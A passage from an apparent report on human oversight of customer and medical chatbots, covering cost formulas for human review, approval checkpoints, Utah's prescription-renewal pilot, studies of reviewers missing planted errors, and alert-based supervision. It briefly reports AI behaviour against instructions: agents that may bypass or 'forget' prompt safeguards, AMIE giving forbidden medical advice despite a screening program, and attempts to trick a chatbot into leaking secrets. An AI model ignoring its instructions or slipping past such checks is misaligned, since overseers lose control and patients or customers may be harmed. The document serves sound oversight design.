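A simple formula shows how the size of the possible loss affects the choice. Suppose the bot gets a share *p* of some type of case wrong and an employee gets a share *q* wrong. Each error causes a loss *L*, and it costs *c* more to have the employee handle a case than to leave it to the bot. The expected cost per case is *pL* if the bot decides and *qL + c* if the employee does. The employee is the better choice when

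(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *q* + *c*/*L*.

Suppose the employee's error rate is 1% and human handling costs an extra $6. If an error costs $500, *c*/*L* is 1.2%, so a person should decide whenever the bot's error rate is above 2.2%. If an error costs $20, *c*/*L* is 30%, so a person is worth the extra cost only when the bot's error rate is above 31%. Microsoft similarly suggests a lower margin of error for a bot used in army recruitment than for one that sells socks.

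Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem, in which a classifier estimates how likely it is to be wrong about each case and gives no answer when the risk is too high. Deciding case by case can work much better than making a single decision for the whole bot. Suppose each error costs $500 and the bot answers 1,000 questions, with an error rate of 1% on 900 of them and 6% on the other 100. Its average error rate is 1.5%, below the threshold of 2.2%, so an insurer that looked only at the average would leave every question to the bot. But referring just the 100 harder questions to an employee would prevent an expected loss of $25 on each at a cost of $6, saving $1,900 in total. The saving depends on whether the bot can recognise the hard questions, which is far from certain.

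The result also depends on whose losses the deployer counts. Suppose the bot wrongly rejects a valid claim for $3,000. The claimant loses $3,000, but the insurer might lose only $50 on average, because few claimants complain. A person should decide once the bot's error rate passes 1.2% if *L* is $3,000, but only once it passes 13% if *L* is $50. An insurer that counted only its own costs would leave too many rejections to the bot.

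Expected losses are also a poor guide to severe harm. In the formula, one loss of $500,000 counts the same as a thousand losses of $500, although most people can recover from losing $500 and few from losing $500,000. Some harms, such as a permanent injury, have no obvious dollar value. A claimant may also have a right to a human decision regardless of cost.

Even for ordinary losses, the deployer may not know the error rates. An insurer, for example, may well have measured its new bot's error rate more carefully than its staff's. If the bot is wrong in 3% of cases and an error costs $500, an employee who is wrong in 1% is well worth $6 a case, but one who is also wrong in 3% only adds cost.

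The formula also compares the bot alone with a person alone, whereas a person in the loop usually sees the bot's recommendation. RenalTeam, a dialysis provider in PDPC's compendium, had its nurses spend a month predicting which patients would need hospital treatment, then ran a model on the same patients' data. The model's precision was 36% better, meaning a smaller share of its warnings were false alarms. Precision doesn't count the patients a predictor misses, so it measures only part of the error rate. RenalTeam still left the final decision to the nurses, with the model as a second opinion, because errors in either direction could affect patients' lives. Under the formula, the model would decide instead if it made fewer errors overall. But a nurse who can see both the patient and the prediction may do better than either the nurse or the model alone, and RenalTeam didn't test that combination.

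The formula is therefore most useful for tasks where losses are moderate and the deployer can correct mistakes. Where harm could be severe or permanent, it is safer to have a person decide unless there is strong evidence for changing that. For tasks that the formula assigns to the bot, the deployer still has to choose whether to supervise it live. Live supervision is worth paying for if someone could step in before the harm occurs. If not, the money is probably better spent on audits and correcting mistakes.

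### When nobody can review every decision

Sometimes there are too many decisions for people to review. Grab, a Singapore ride-hailing company, told PDPC that its AI has to make over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each one, Grab would need more than 830 people reviewing at any moment, and passengers would wait longer for a car. Grab chose a human-out-of-the-loop design and continuously reviews the model's performance.

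Besides the volume of decisions, Grab considered that a poor allocation often does little or no harm to life. Without that second reason, the volume would have been an argument against automating the decisions at all. Feasibility limits which designs a deployer can use, but the deployer still has to check that one of them is good enough. If the use calls for human-in-the-loop and nobody can provide it, the deployer can give the bot fewer tasks, make customers wait, or not use a bot.

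Chatbot deployers usually have more time for human approval than Grab does. A customer who asks about a claim at midnight can often wait until morning for the part of the answer that needs approval, whereas delay would defeat the purpose of a driverless vehicle, another of PDPC's examples. A chatbot deployer that calls human approval infeasible may only mean that it is expensive, which should be weighed in the cost comparison above.

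Human-in-the-loop is the wrong design, even for a highly sensitive message, when waiting for a person to approve the reply would be dangerous. If a customer tells the insurance bot that she is having chest pains, the bot should give her the emergency number at once and alert an employee at the same time.

### When the chatbot can act as well as talk

A chatbot that can change records or move money needs a grade for each action, because a routine conversation can lead to a serious action. A request to change the bank account on an insurance policy sounds much like a request to change the address. But if the bot changes the bank account for an impostor, the insurer may pay the next claim to the impostor.

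In the June 2026 text of its framework for AI agents, IMDA asks organisations to define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve what the agent does. It suggests four kinds:

- High-stakes actions and decisions, including edits to sensitive data. The change of bank account would belong here.
- Irreversible actions, such as payments.
- Unusual behaviour, for instance if the insurance bot opens records that have nothing to do with the customer's claim.
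- Actions that users have chosen to approve themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

A checkpoint can also come before the final decision. At Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, AI agents read customers' tax and company documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. Staff check the work after the agents assess the income documents and again at the end. An insurer could likewise have an employee confirm the facts of a claim before the bot recommends a decision, so that she does not have to find a factual error in a persuasive recommendation.

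Dayos, a business software company, shows how grades can lead to designs for actions. It replaced its internal IT helpdesk system with an AI agent and scored every type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether the company could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
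| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 30% | Corrections to how systems exchange data | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing; people do the work |

The top tier is stricter than human-in-the-loop. Dayos considers these changes too risky for an agent to carry out at present, though it will reconsider as safeguards improve. An insurer might similarly keep the bot from working on claims after a death, even as a drafter.

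The lowest tier is more questionable. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but if an impostor obtains a new password, the company cannot take back the files the impostor has read, even though it can change the password again. Asking the user to confirm does not protect the company when the user is the impostor. A deployer that grades actions by reversibility should therefore ask whether it could undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

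How a deployer enforces a checkpoint matters as much as where the checkpoint is. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use through chat apps, IMDA recommends enforcing approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" safeguards in its prompt. The insurance bot's payment system should therefore refuse any payment above the limit unless an employee has approved it. If the insurer merely instructs the bot to ask first, the payments are human-in-the-loop only while the bot follows that instruction.

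Limits on what the agent can do may reduce the need for approvals. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the records that the agent may use, the rules for expense claims, and a maximum total payment. Specialised hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Nobody has to approve each salary, but a mistake within the limits could still go through. In the formula, a limit makes *L* smaller. If the insurance bot can never pay out more than $100 in error, and the other figures stay the same, the threshold for human approval rises from 2.2% to 7%.

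A person can also review the messages sent to a chatbot instead of its replies. At Stability Solutions, which builds systems for verifying data, employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach the company's public chatbot, so they can remove attempts to trick it into revealing trade secrets or personal data. Like approving replies, this makes users wait. It also doesn't catch wrong answers to innocent questions, so it suits a deployer that worries more about attackers than about errors.

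Hong Kong's privacy regulator gives similar advice on actions in its August 2026 guidance on agentic AI. It recommends human-in-the-loop oversight where an agent's decisions may have a significant impact on individuals, including high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions (PCPD, 2026). Its examples are sending personal data to third parties, permanently deleting personal data and changing system settings. The first could affect an insurer quite often, since its bot might routinely send a claimant's details to a repair firm. To keep this manageable, an employee could approve each firm once and the software could block all others, though this is weaker than approving each transfer.

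PCPD defines human-in-the-loop more loosely than Singapore's PDPC does. PCPD requires people to retain control of the decision-making process to prevent or reduce errors, while PDPC requires an affirmative act before a decision can go ahead. A supervisor with a stop button might meet PCPD's definition, but requiring approval is the safer interpretation because PCPD also writes that organisations should keep "final control" over decisions with a significant impact.

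### Relaxing a design over time

Many deployers start with close oversight and loosen it as they gain confidence. TAIGER told PDPC that its clients first verify every result and enter corrections in a reporting tab, and that it uses those corrections to fix the software before the clients move to scheduled checks. Human review in this first stage protects the client and shows how often the software is wrong.

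An insurer could do the same by having employees approve all of the bot's replies for the first few months. The insurer would need to record why employees changed a draft, since rewording a clumsy sentence is very different from correcting a deadline. It should also relax the approval requirement one task at a time, because a good record on claim status doesn't justify letting the bot reject claims.

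A deployer can also keep the same design and widen the group of people its mistakes could affect. Singapore's Government Technology Agency introduced AI coding assistants this way, according to IMDA. At first, only its own employees could use them, only on lower-risk systems, and without connections to certain outside tools. The agency is now extending them to developers in other government bodies, and then to outside contractors. An insurance bot could similarly serve the insurer's own staff first, then the holders of one simple policy.

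These plans need a clear condition for moving to the next stage. Stability Solutions expects that it will no longer need to vet messages once its chatbot is safer and more reliable, but the published account gives no error rate at which vetting would end. Without a number fixed in advance, a company that wants to save staff time can easily persuade itself that the bot is ready.

### What a clean record proves

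Suppose employees review 300 of the insurance bot's replies and find no errors. If the bot's true error rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. At 20,000 replies a month, that would still allow up to about 200 wrong ones.

If a chatbot gives *n* replies without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is roughly 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 error-free replies. The number needed depends on the loss an error would cause. If each error costs $500 and the threshold is 2.2%, about 135 error-free replies would be enough. If one wrong answer could cause a serious injury, even 3,000 may be too few.

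The calculation assumes that the reviewed replies are typical of those the bot will give later. If 280 of the 300 were about opening hours and only 20 were about what a policy covers, those 20 clean replies would bound the error rate on coverage questions at about 14%. The insurer therefore has to count each type of question separately. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error, but people who check reliable systems tend to overlook mistakes. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, 300 apparently clean replies bound the true rate at 2% instead of 1%.

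A record also applies only to the version of the bot that produced it. If the insurer replaces the underlying language model, the 300 replies are evidence about a system it no longer uses. IMDA lists model updates, changes to tools and worsening performance among the triggers for a review, and suggests that a model update or a change in autonomy may need a full review. For a chatbot, it would be sensible to go back to approving replies after such a change until the new version has its own record.

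### Utah's prescription renewals

A pilot in Utah relaxes oversight of a medical chatbot in stages. The chatbot, made by the startup Doctronic, reviews a patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and decides whether to renew a licensed provider's existing prescription. Under the plan described in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, then the chatbot handles renewals in that class on its own. It would still pass uncertain cases to a doctor, as Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) also notes. The pilot covers 190 common medications and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables.

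State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah officials waived those requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Patient protection therefore depends largely on the terms of the pilot.

The plan sensibly counts reviews by class of medication, because a clean record on one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. A class with 250 reviews and no errors would have an error rate below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. But Becker's mentions only a required number of reviews, with no maximum number of disagreements. If a class could move on after 250 reviews whatever the doctors found, the reviews would protect the first 250 patients without showing that the next ones were safe.

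The first results make this more than a technicality. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports figures from the first five months, which for every 1,000 requests work out roughly as follows:

| What the chatbot did | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, where the doctor wanted more information, such as lab results |
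| Passed the case to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87, where the doctor thought the chatbot too cautious |

The 87 overcautious referrals take up doctors' time but should do patients little harm, and the state says it is in no hurry to reduce them. The choice of design depends on the 65. At present a doctor can ask for the missing lab result before the patient gets the drug. If the chatbot worked autonomously and behaved the same way, these renewals would go straight to a pharmacy, because it did not rate them uncertain enough to refer. Many might be harmless, since a doctor who wants more information has not necessarily found a mistake. Still, at this rate doctors would question about 22 of the first 250 renewals in a typical class.

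Doctronic's earlier evidence looked much better. The company told regulators that its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That result is not directly comparable with the renewal result, because the company reviewed the urgent care cases itself and planning urgent treatment is a different task from renewing a prescription. These differences are a good reason to judge readiness by the renewals alone.

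In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend its pilot of prescription renewals by chatbot. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes Utah as the first US state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. The state's AI policy office replied to the board that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which doctors review every recommendation. Both descriptions are fair, since the paper describes the planned design and the office described the design at the time. The present design is human-in-the-loop, and the planned one resembles Microsoft's bot, which handles simple requests and refers the rest.

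More fundamentally, the board argues that renewals are not simple, since they require clinical judgement to adjust doses, watch for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. The state answers that the chatbot may not change treatment plans, start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances. Those limits rule out some dangerous actions but do not ensure that an unchanged renewal is safe for a patient whose health has changed. Its safety depends on whether the chatbot asks the right questions and refers the right patients. The 65 disputed renewals in every 1,000 are a reason to keep doctors in the loop for now.

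TechTarget cites Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an AI tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Staged relaxation is especially vulnerable to this because the vendor can change the tool after the period of full review ends. Utah could reduce the risk by requiring a new set of reviews whenever Doctronic changes the model or adds a class of drugs. It could also return a class to full review if spot checks find more than a set number of renewals that a doctor would have held back.

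## What does approval of every reply catch, and what does it miss?

Approval catches many errors that a reviewer can spot from her own knowledge, such as advice that contradicts local practice. It misses many omissions and many errors that sound plausible. Doctors in Utah's pilot questioned about 9% of the renewals the chatbot recommended, but that figure doesn't measure how many unsafe ones they approved. To measure misses, researchers have to know in advance which drafts are wrong, and most studies that come close to this involve doctors.

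### Drafts with planted errors

Many American clinics let patients write to their doctor through a secure website called a patient portal. A language model can draft the reply, which the doctor then sends, edits or discards. In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI drafts, four of which contained serious errors:

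- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a stomach bug as the explanation for a child's symptoms, which in fact pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. The average doctor therefore missed at least 2.6 of the four errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, so a deployer shouldn't rely on reviewers' impressions of how well the system works.

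The simulation was small, and four errors can't represent every kind of mistake. Doctors might also be more careful with real patients. But 22% of the drafts contained a serious error, probably far more than in a working clinic, and people find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. The miss rate in practice could be higher or lower than 65%. The published figures also don't show how often the same doctors would have made comparable mistakes without a draft.

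*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed written cases, rather than checking replies. Both groups could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but for one group the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 29 percentage points. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so such training does not seem to be enough to prevent these mistakes.

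### What reviewers improve

The most favourable evidence comes from an Indian eye hospital. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts for others, and told the AI how to revise its drafts for the rest. Other surgeons in the group then rated the answers without knowing how each was produced. They rated answers written from scratch as harmful 14 times, edited drafts 7 times, and drafts the AI revised on instruction 5 times.

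Doctors who edited a draft therefore did better than doctors who wrote from scratch, with at most half as many harmful ratings. But nobody rated the drafts before the doctors reviewed them, so the study can't separate the effect of the review from the quality of the drafts. Length may also explain part of the difference. The surgeons' own answers averaged 90 characters and the edited drafts 335, and a very short answer can easily leave out a warning.

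Sharma and colleagues describe errors that the surgeons caught. A surgeon corrected one draft that assured patients cataract surgery involves no needle in the eye. Another draft told patients to fast for six hours, as for a general anaesthetic, when the usual local anaesthetic requires only two. The surgeons also changed prices from dollars to rupees and replaced the name of an operation with the one more common in India. Similarly, an employee of a shop or an insurer could correct a draft because they know that the returns desk has moved or that the policy changed last week.

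*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a further benefit. In one study it covers, which used 21 questions about the retina, answers by an expert with AI were rated higher for quality than those by experts or AI alone. But GPT-4 alone did about as well as the experts on safety.

*For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports a much larger effect. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, which would mean reviewers removed almost nine in ten. These errors are probably easier to catch than those in a chatbot's reply, which usually reads just as well when it is wrong. Speech recognition often turns a word into one that makes no sense in context, and a doctor who checks her own dictation knows what she said.

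### When clinicians can ignore the draft

In everyday work, clinicians often don't use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used 19.4% of them. The share varies a good deal between hospitals. At one outside the English-speaking world, clinicians used the draft as a template in 58% of cases, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots almost always needed to edit a draft before sending it.

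This looks much more careful than the behaviour in Biro's simulation, but ignoring a draft is different from approving it. A clinician who ignores a draft writes her own reply, so the patient is unlikely to receive the AI's mistake. An employee who reviews a chatbot's replies while customers wait has much more reason to accept them.

The drafts that clinicians use are also not a random sample. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) predicts that obvious surface flaws will put clinicians off a draft, while subtler errors of clinical reasoning may slip through. If that is right, a clinic could discard four drafts in five and still send a fair number of wrong replies.

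### A doctor between AMIE and the patient

Google has tested approval with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research chatbot that asks patients directly about their symptoms and works out possible diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, gave a version of it strict instructions not to offer individual medical advice during the interview. Afterwards it wrote a case note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. An experienced doctor could read the whole conversation, edit the note and the message, and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

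Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, with the interview and draft done once by AMIE, once by an early-career doctor, and once by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 overseeing doctors did not know which of these had produced a case. Independent doctors then rated both the original and edited versions.

With oversight included, AMIE's cases rated best overall. The overseers accepted its message in 93.3% of scenarios, sometimes after changing it. But their edits did little for its diagnoses:

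| Who did the interview and draft | Edits improved the diagnosis | Overseer accepted the message |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 6.7% of scenarios | 93.3% |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Early-career doctor | 20% | 80% |

The overseers' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in 4 scenarios and worsened it in 13. The raters also judged that, in most cases, the overseers had not edited the notes appropriately. The overseers weren't necessarily careless, because AMIE's diagnoses were good to begin with, so changes had more room to worsen them than to improve them. Trust in machines isn't an obvious explanation either, because the overseers didn't know which cases came from a machine, although they may have guessed from the length of AMIE's notes.

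Some problems arose before the overseer saw the case. AMIE gave individual medical advice in about 10% of the interviews, even though a second program screened each message for it. A doctor who approves the final message can't take back advice the patient has already read. AMIE also covered only 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important to ask about. That was better than either group of clinicians, but an overseer who reads the conversation still has to notice which symptoms were missed.

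Vedadi and colleagues note that their set-up does not replicate existing clinical practice and probably underestimates clinicians. The study is therefore weak evidence that AMIE is better than a nurse or a young doctor. It is more useful as a warning to deployers that reviewers of a good chatbot may have few errors to correct and many chances to make a sound draft worse.

### Caddy and its supervisors

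Caddy is an assistant for staff at Citizens Advice, a network of British charities that helps people with problems such as debt, benefits and housing. When an adviser asks about a client's problem, Caddy searches a small set of trusted sources, mainly the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor then reviews, edits and approves the answer, according to Stanford Law School. The adviser sees the answer only after this step, according to the developers' page *Introducing Caddy*.

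The design has two advantages over the patient-message systems. The links let the supervisor compare the draft with its source instead of relying on memory, and the adviser, who speaks to the client, may notice that an approved answer doesn't fit the client's circumstances. If the supervisor missed 40% of errors and the adviser missed half of those, one error in five would reach the client. In practice the adviser may miss more than half, because an adviser who knows that a supervisor has approved an answer has less reason to question it.

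UKAuthority's *iAI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that 80% of Caddy's answers were good enough to pass on without revision, based on early results from over 1,000 calls in a randomised trial. Supervisors would then have something to fix in about one answer in five, though not necessarily a serious error. A member of the team called the results "not perfect". The government's page *Frontline services* reports that Caddy halved the time advisers took to respond and doubled their confidence in their answers.

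These results are encouraging for a busy service, but they don't include how many wrong answers supervisors approved. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether the rise in advisers' confidence is good or harmful, since confident advisers are less likely to look anything up and catch a wrong answer.

*Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, from the British debt charity Money Advice Trust, describes two pilots in which AI drafted over 500 letters confirming the advice clients had received. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed only two or three minutes of editing. An adviser who remembers the conversation is well placed to check such a letter, but she can still miss an error. These figures don't count missed errors, which only a second, independent check would find.

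### Why reviewers miss errors

Much of the research on missed errors concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of this bias. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even this group misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, although they could examine the images themselves.

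Reviewers of text face the related problem of anchoring, in which they start from the draft's answer and don't move far enough from it. One surgeon in the Indian study would have told patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair, but he left in the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". The surgeons directly edited only 34 of 144 drafts. The average times reported by Sharma and colleagues imply that the surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left alone. That is enough to read about 60 words, so they probably read the drafts and decided that the differences weren't worth correcting.

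The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people also defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Someone reviewing chatbot replies will therefore tend to check opening hours properly but take a complicated answer about eligibility on trust.

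Biro and colleagues suspected that the good drafts in their simulation had made the doctors less vigilant. An employee who has just approved 199 sound replies has little reason to expect a problem with the next one. Heavy workloads, which Medical Economics lists among the possible causes, probably make this worse. But time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because flawed advice misled the doctors in Pakistan even though they had 75 minutes for six cases.

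Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because nothing on the screen is wrong. Only five of the 20 doctors in Biro's simulation flagged the missing diabetic emergency. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails* explains that a busy clinician can find such a gap only by going beyond the patient's question and applying a checklist unprompted. Omissions are also common. In a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real patient-portal conversations, AI drafts frequently skipped follow-up questions, Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. A reviewer may also lack the information to notice the gap, as with the insurance bot that never asked where the water came from.

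### How many errors remain?

If a share *e* of drafts is seriously wrong and reviewers miss a share *m* of those errors, then *e* × *m* of the replies sent are wrong. For example, if 5% of drafts are wrong and reviewers miss 40% of the errors, 2% of the replies sent are wrong. These figures and those in the table are illustrative, except the 65%, which comes from Biro's simulation.

| Drafts seriously wrong | Errors that reviewers miss | Wrong replies sent, per 10,000 |
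|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 200 |
| 5% | 65% | 325 |
| 1% | 40% | 40 |
| 1% | 80% | 80 |

No single study has measured both how often a working chatbot drafts dangerous replies and how often reviewers miss them. In an early study by Chen and colleagues, summarised by Hu and colleagues, six cancer doctors assessed GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented patient messages. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If reviewers missed 65% of these, roughly 4.6% of replies would still be dangerous after review. That estimate combines different doctors, drafts and kinds of error, and it is probably too high for current models because GPT-4 is now old.

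Better models will reduce *e*, the share of drafts that are wrong, but they may increase *m*, the share of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a new model cuts *e* from 5% to 1%, but its reliability makes reviewers less alert, so *m* rises from 40% to 80%. The number of wrong replies sent falls from 200 to 80 per 10,000. It would have fallen to 40 if reviewers had stayed as alert as before.

The simple formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If reviewers spoil a share *i* of the correct drafts, the error rate after review becomes *em* + (1 − *e*)*i*. Suppose *m* is 40% and *i* is 1%. If 5% of the drafts were wrong before review, review would reduce the error rate to just under 3%. But if only 0.5% were wrong, review would raise it to about 1.2%. The AMIE study doesn't provide a value for *i*, because a somewhat worse list of diagnoses is not the same as a serious error.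 Its 13 worsened cases are still a good reason for a deployer to measure *i* instead of assuming it is zero.

The miss rate also affects whether approval is worth paying for. By the insurer's earlier figures, each error costs $500 and an employee's time costs $6 per case. If 5% of drafts are wrong and she misses 40% of the errors but introduces none of her own, she prevents an average loss of $15 per reply. If she misses 80%, she prevents only $5, less than the $6 her time costs. The insurer would then do better to make her checking more effective or have her write the sensitive replies herself.

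### What makes reviewers more careful?

Marking doubtful answers has the best direct evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group was told how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests and saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the group that saw only the recommendations.

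This is a worthwhile gain, though the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The marking also has to be accurate, because if the rating models make the same mistake as the chatbot, the reviewer sees a green light beside a wrong answer and may check it even less. Explanations from the AI are less promising. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A link to the relevant policy passage, as Caddy provides, seems safer because the reviewer can check the passage herself.

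An automated checker could also look for omissions, which people find hard to notice. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails* describes one that compares drafts against a list of error types and uses material retrieved from the clinic's own context. For an insurance bot, even a fixed list of required questions would help. For example, the software could hide the approve button until the file records where the water came from.

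The labelling experiment supports making corrections easier, as does the Indian study, more loosely. The surgeons changed 35.4% of drafts when they could tell the AI what to fix and 23.6% when they had to edit the text themselves, and the raters judged the resulting answers significantly less harmful. But the AI carried out five instructions wrongly, for instance by deleting the wrong sentence. Highlighting the changes helped the surgeons notice these mistakes.

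Requiring a written reason is a more doubtful remedy, and its effect depends largely on when the reviewer has to give one. Sharma and colleagues suggest requiring doctors to justify their edits. That could easily discourage edits, because it adds work to correcting a draft and none to accepting it. It would be better to ask for a reason, such as the supporting policy clause, when the reviewer approves a sensitive reply. Reviewers could still learn to paste the same sentence every time, so a deployer should try this on a small scale and count the errors before adopting it.

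Limits on workload are sensible, but the studies that blame fatigue did not compare lighter and heavier workloads. A chatbot deployer could at least remove pointless reviewing, such as approval of greetings and other harmless replies. The New York system gave staff more to read for no benefit by drafting replies to every message, including the 80% that were never answered.

Planting errors is the most useful way to find out whether reviewers catch mistakes. The deployer occasionally adds a draft with a known mistake to the queue, and the software stops it from reaching a customer if the reviewer approves it. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, although Biro and colleagues used them to measure attention and did not test whether they improve it. The planted mistakes should include omissions and plausible wrong answers as well as typos, or the test will overstate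 how well reviewers catch errors.

Even a small test gives a useful estimate. If reviewers miss 20 of 50 planted errors, the miss rate is probably between about 27% and 54%. The deployer can multiply that rate by an estimate of how often drafts are wrong to find how many wrong replies get approved, and can decide before the test what rate it will accept. If the result is too high for replies about rejected claims or medical advice, employees should write those replies from the customer's messages, without a draft from the bot.

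## Can one person supervise many conversations at once?

One person can supervise several chatbot conversations at once, though usually fewer than a simple calculation would give. The supervisor can't read every message, so she relies on alerts to find the conversations where she should step in. If an alert is late or missing, the bot's mistake reaches the customer.

### What the supervisor sees

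Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, describe a system used at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. In August 2024, customer service workers on its shopping site Taobao supervised a chatbot that handled standard problems. Each of the bot's chats was assigned to a worker, who could follow it on a dedicated screen while she helped other customers herself. A monitoring program alerted her when a chat seemed likely to fail, and she then took over and finished it. She could also take over without an alert. Wang and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop, but by PDPC's definitions it is human-over-the-loop, because the bot's replies went out without approval.

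The workers took over often. Of the 11,069 chats that the bot began, it finished only 35% by itself.

Alibaba's program watched for requests beyond the bot's abilities and for signs of frustration. An insurer could use a wider set of triggers:

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | "Can I talk to someone?" | Many people who need help don't ask |
| The bot has low confidence | It finds two policy passages that conflict | It can be confident and wrong |
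| The conversation reaches a listed topic | A death, an injury or suspected fraud | Customers describe these in unexpected words |
| The customer seems distressed | Angry or frightened messages | Software judges emotion poorly, and the signs may appear late |
| The bot fails repeatedly | The customer asks the same question a third time | The customer has already lost time and patience |
| A second model finds a problem | A reply contradicts the policy | It may make the same mistake as the first |

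Some of these triggers appear in Microsoft's (2018) guidelines for bot developers. Microsoft asked for ready access to a human moderator wherever a conversation might require human judgement. It said that a bot dealing with consequential matters should transfer users to a person as soon as they ask for one or otherwise show that they want one, or when the bot detects dissatisfaction. Microsoft's reason was that users who feel trapped with a bot lose trust in it. Cheng (2018), in *Microsoft introduces guidelines for developing responsible conversational AI*, called the guidelines a work in progress.

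A Microsoft training page is less strict about requests for a person. It says a bot need not grant every request immediately, as long as it can detect when to hand off, and suggests using signals of reliability and sentiment to decide. That is reasonable for a bot that sells socks, since some customers would otherwise skip a bot that could have helped them in seconds. For an insurance claim, the 2018 rule is better because a direct request is the trigger that requires the least judgment from software, and a customer who has to argue with a bot to reach a person may give up on a valid claim.

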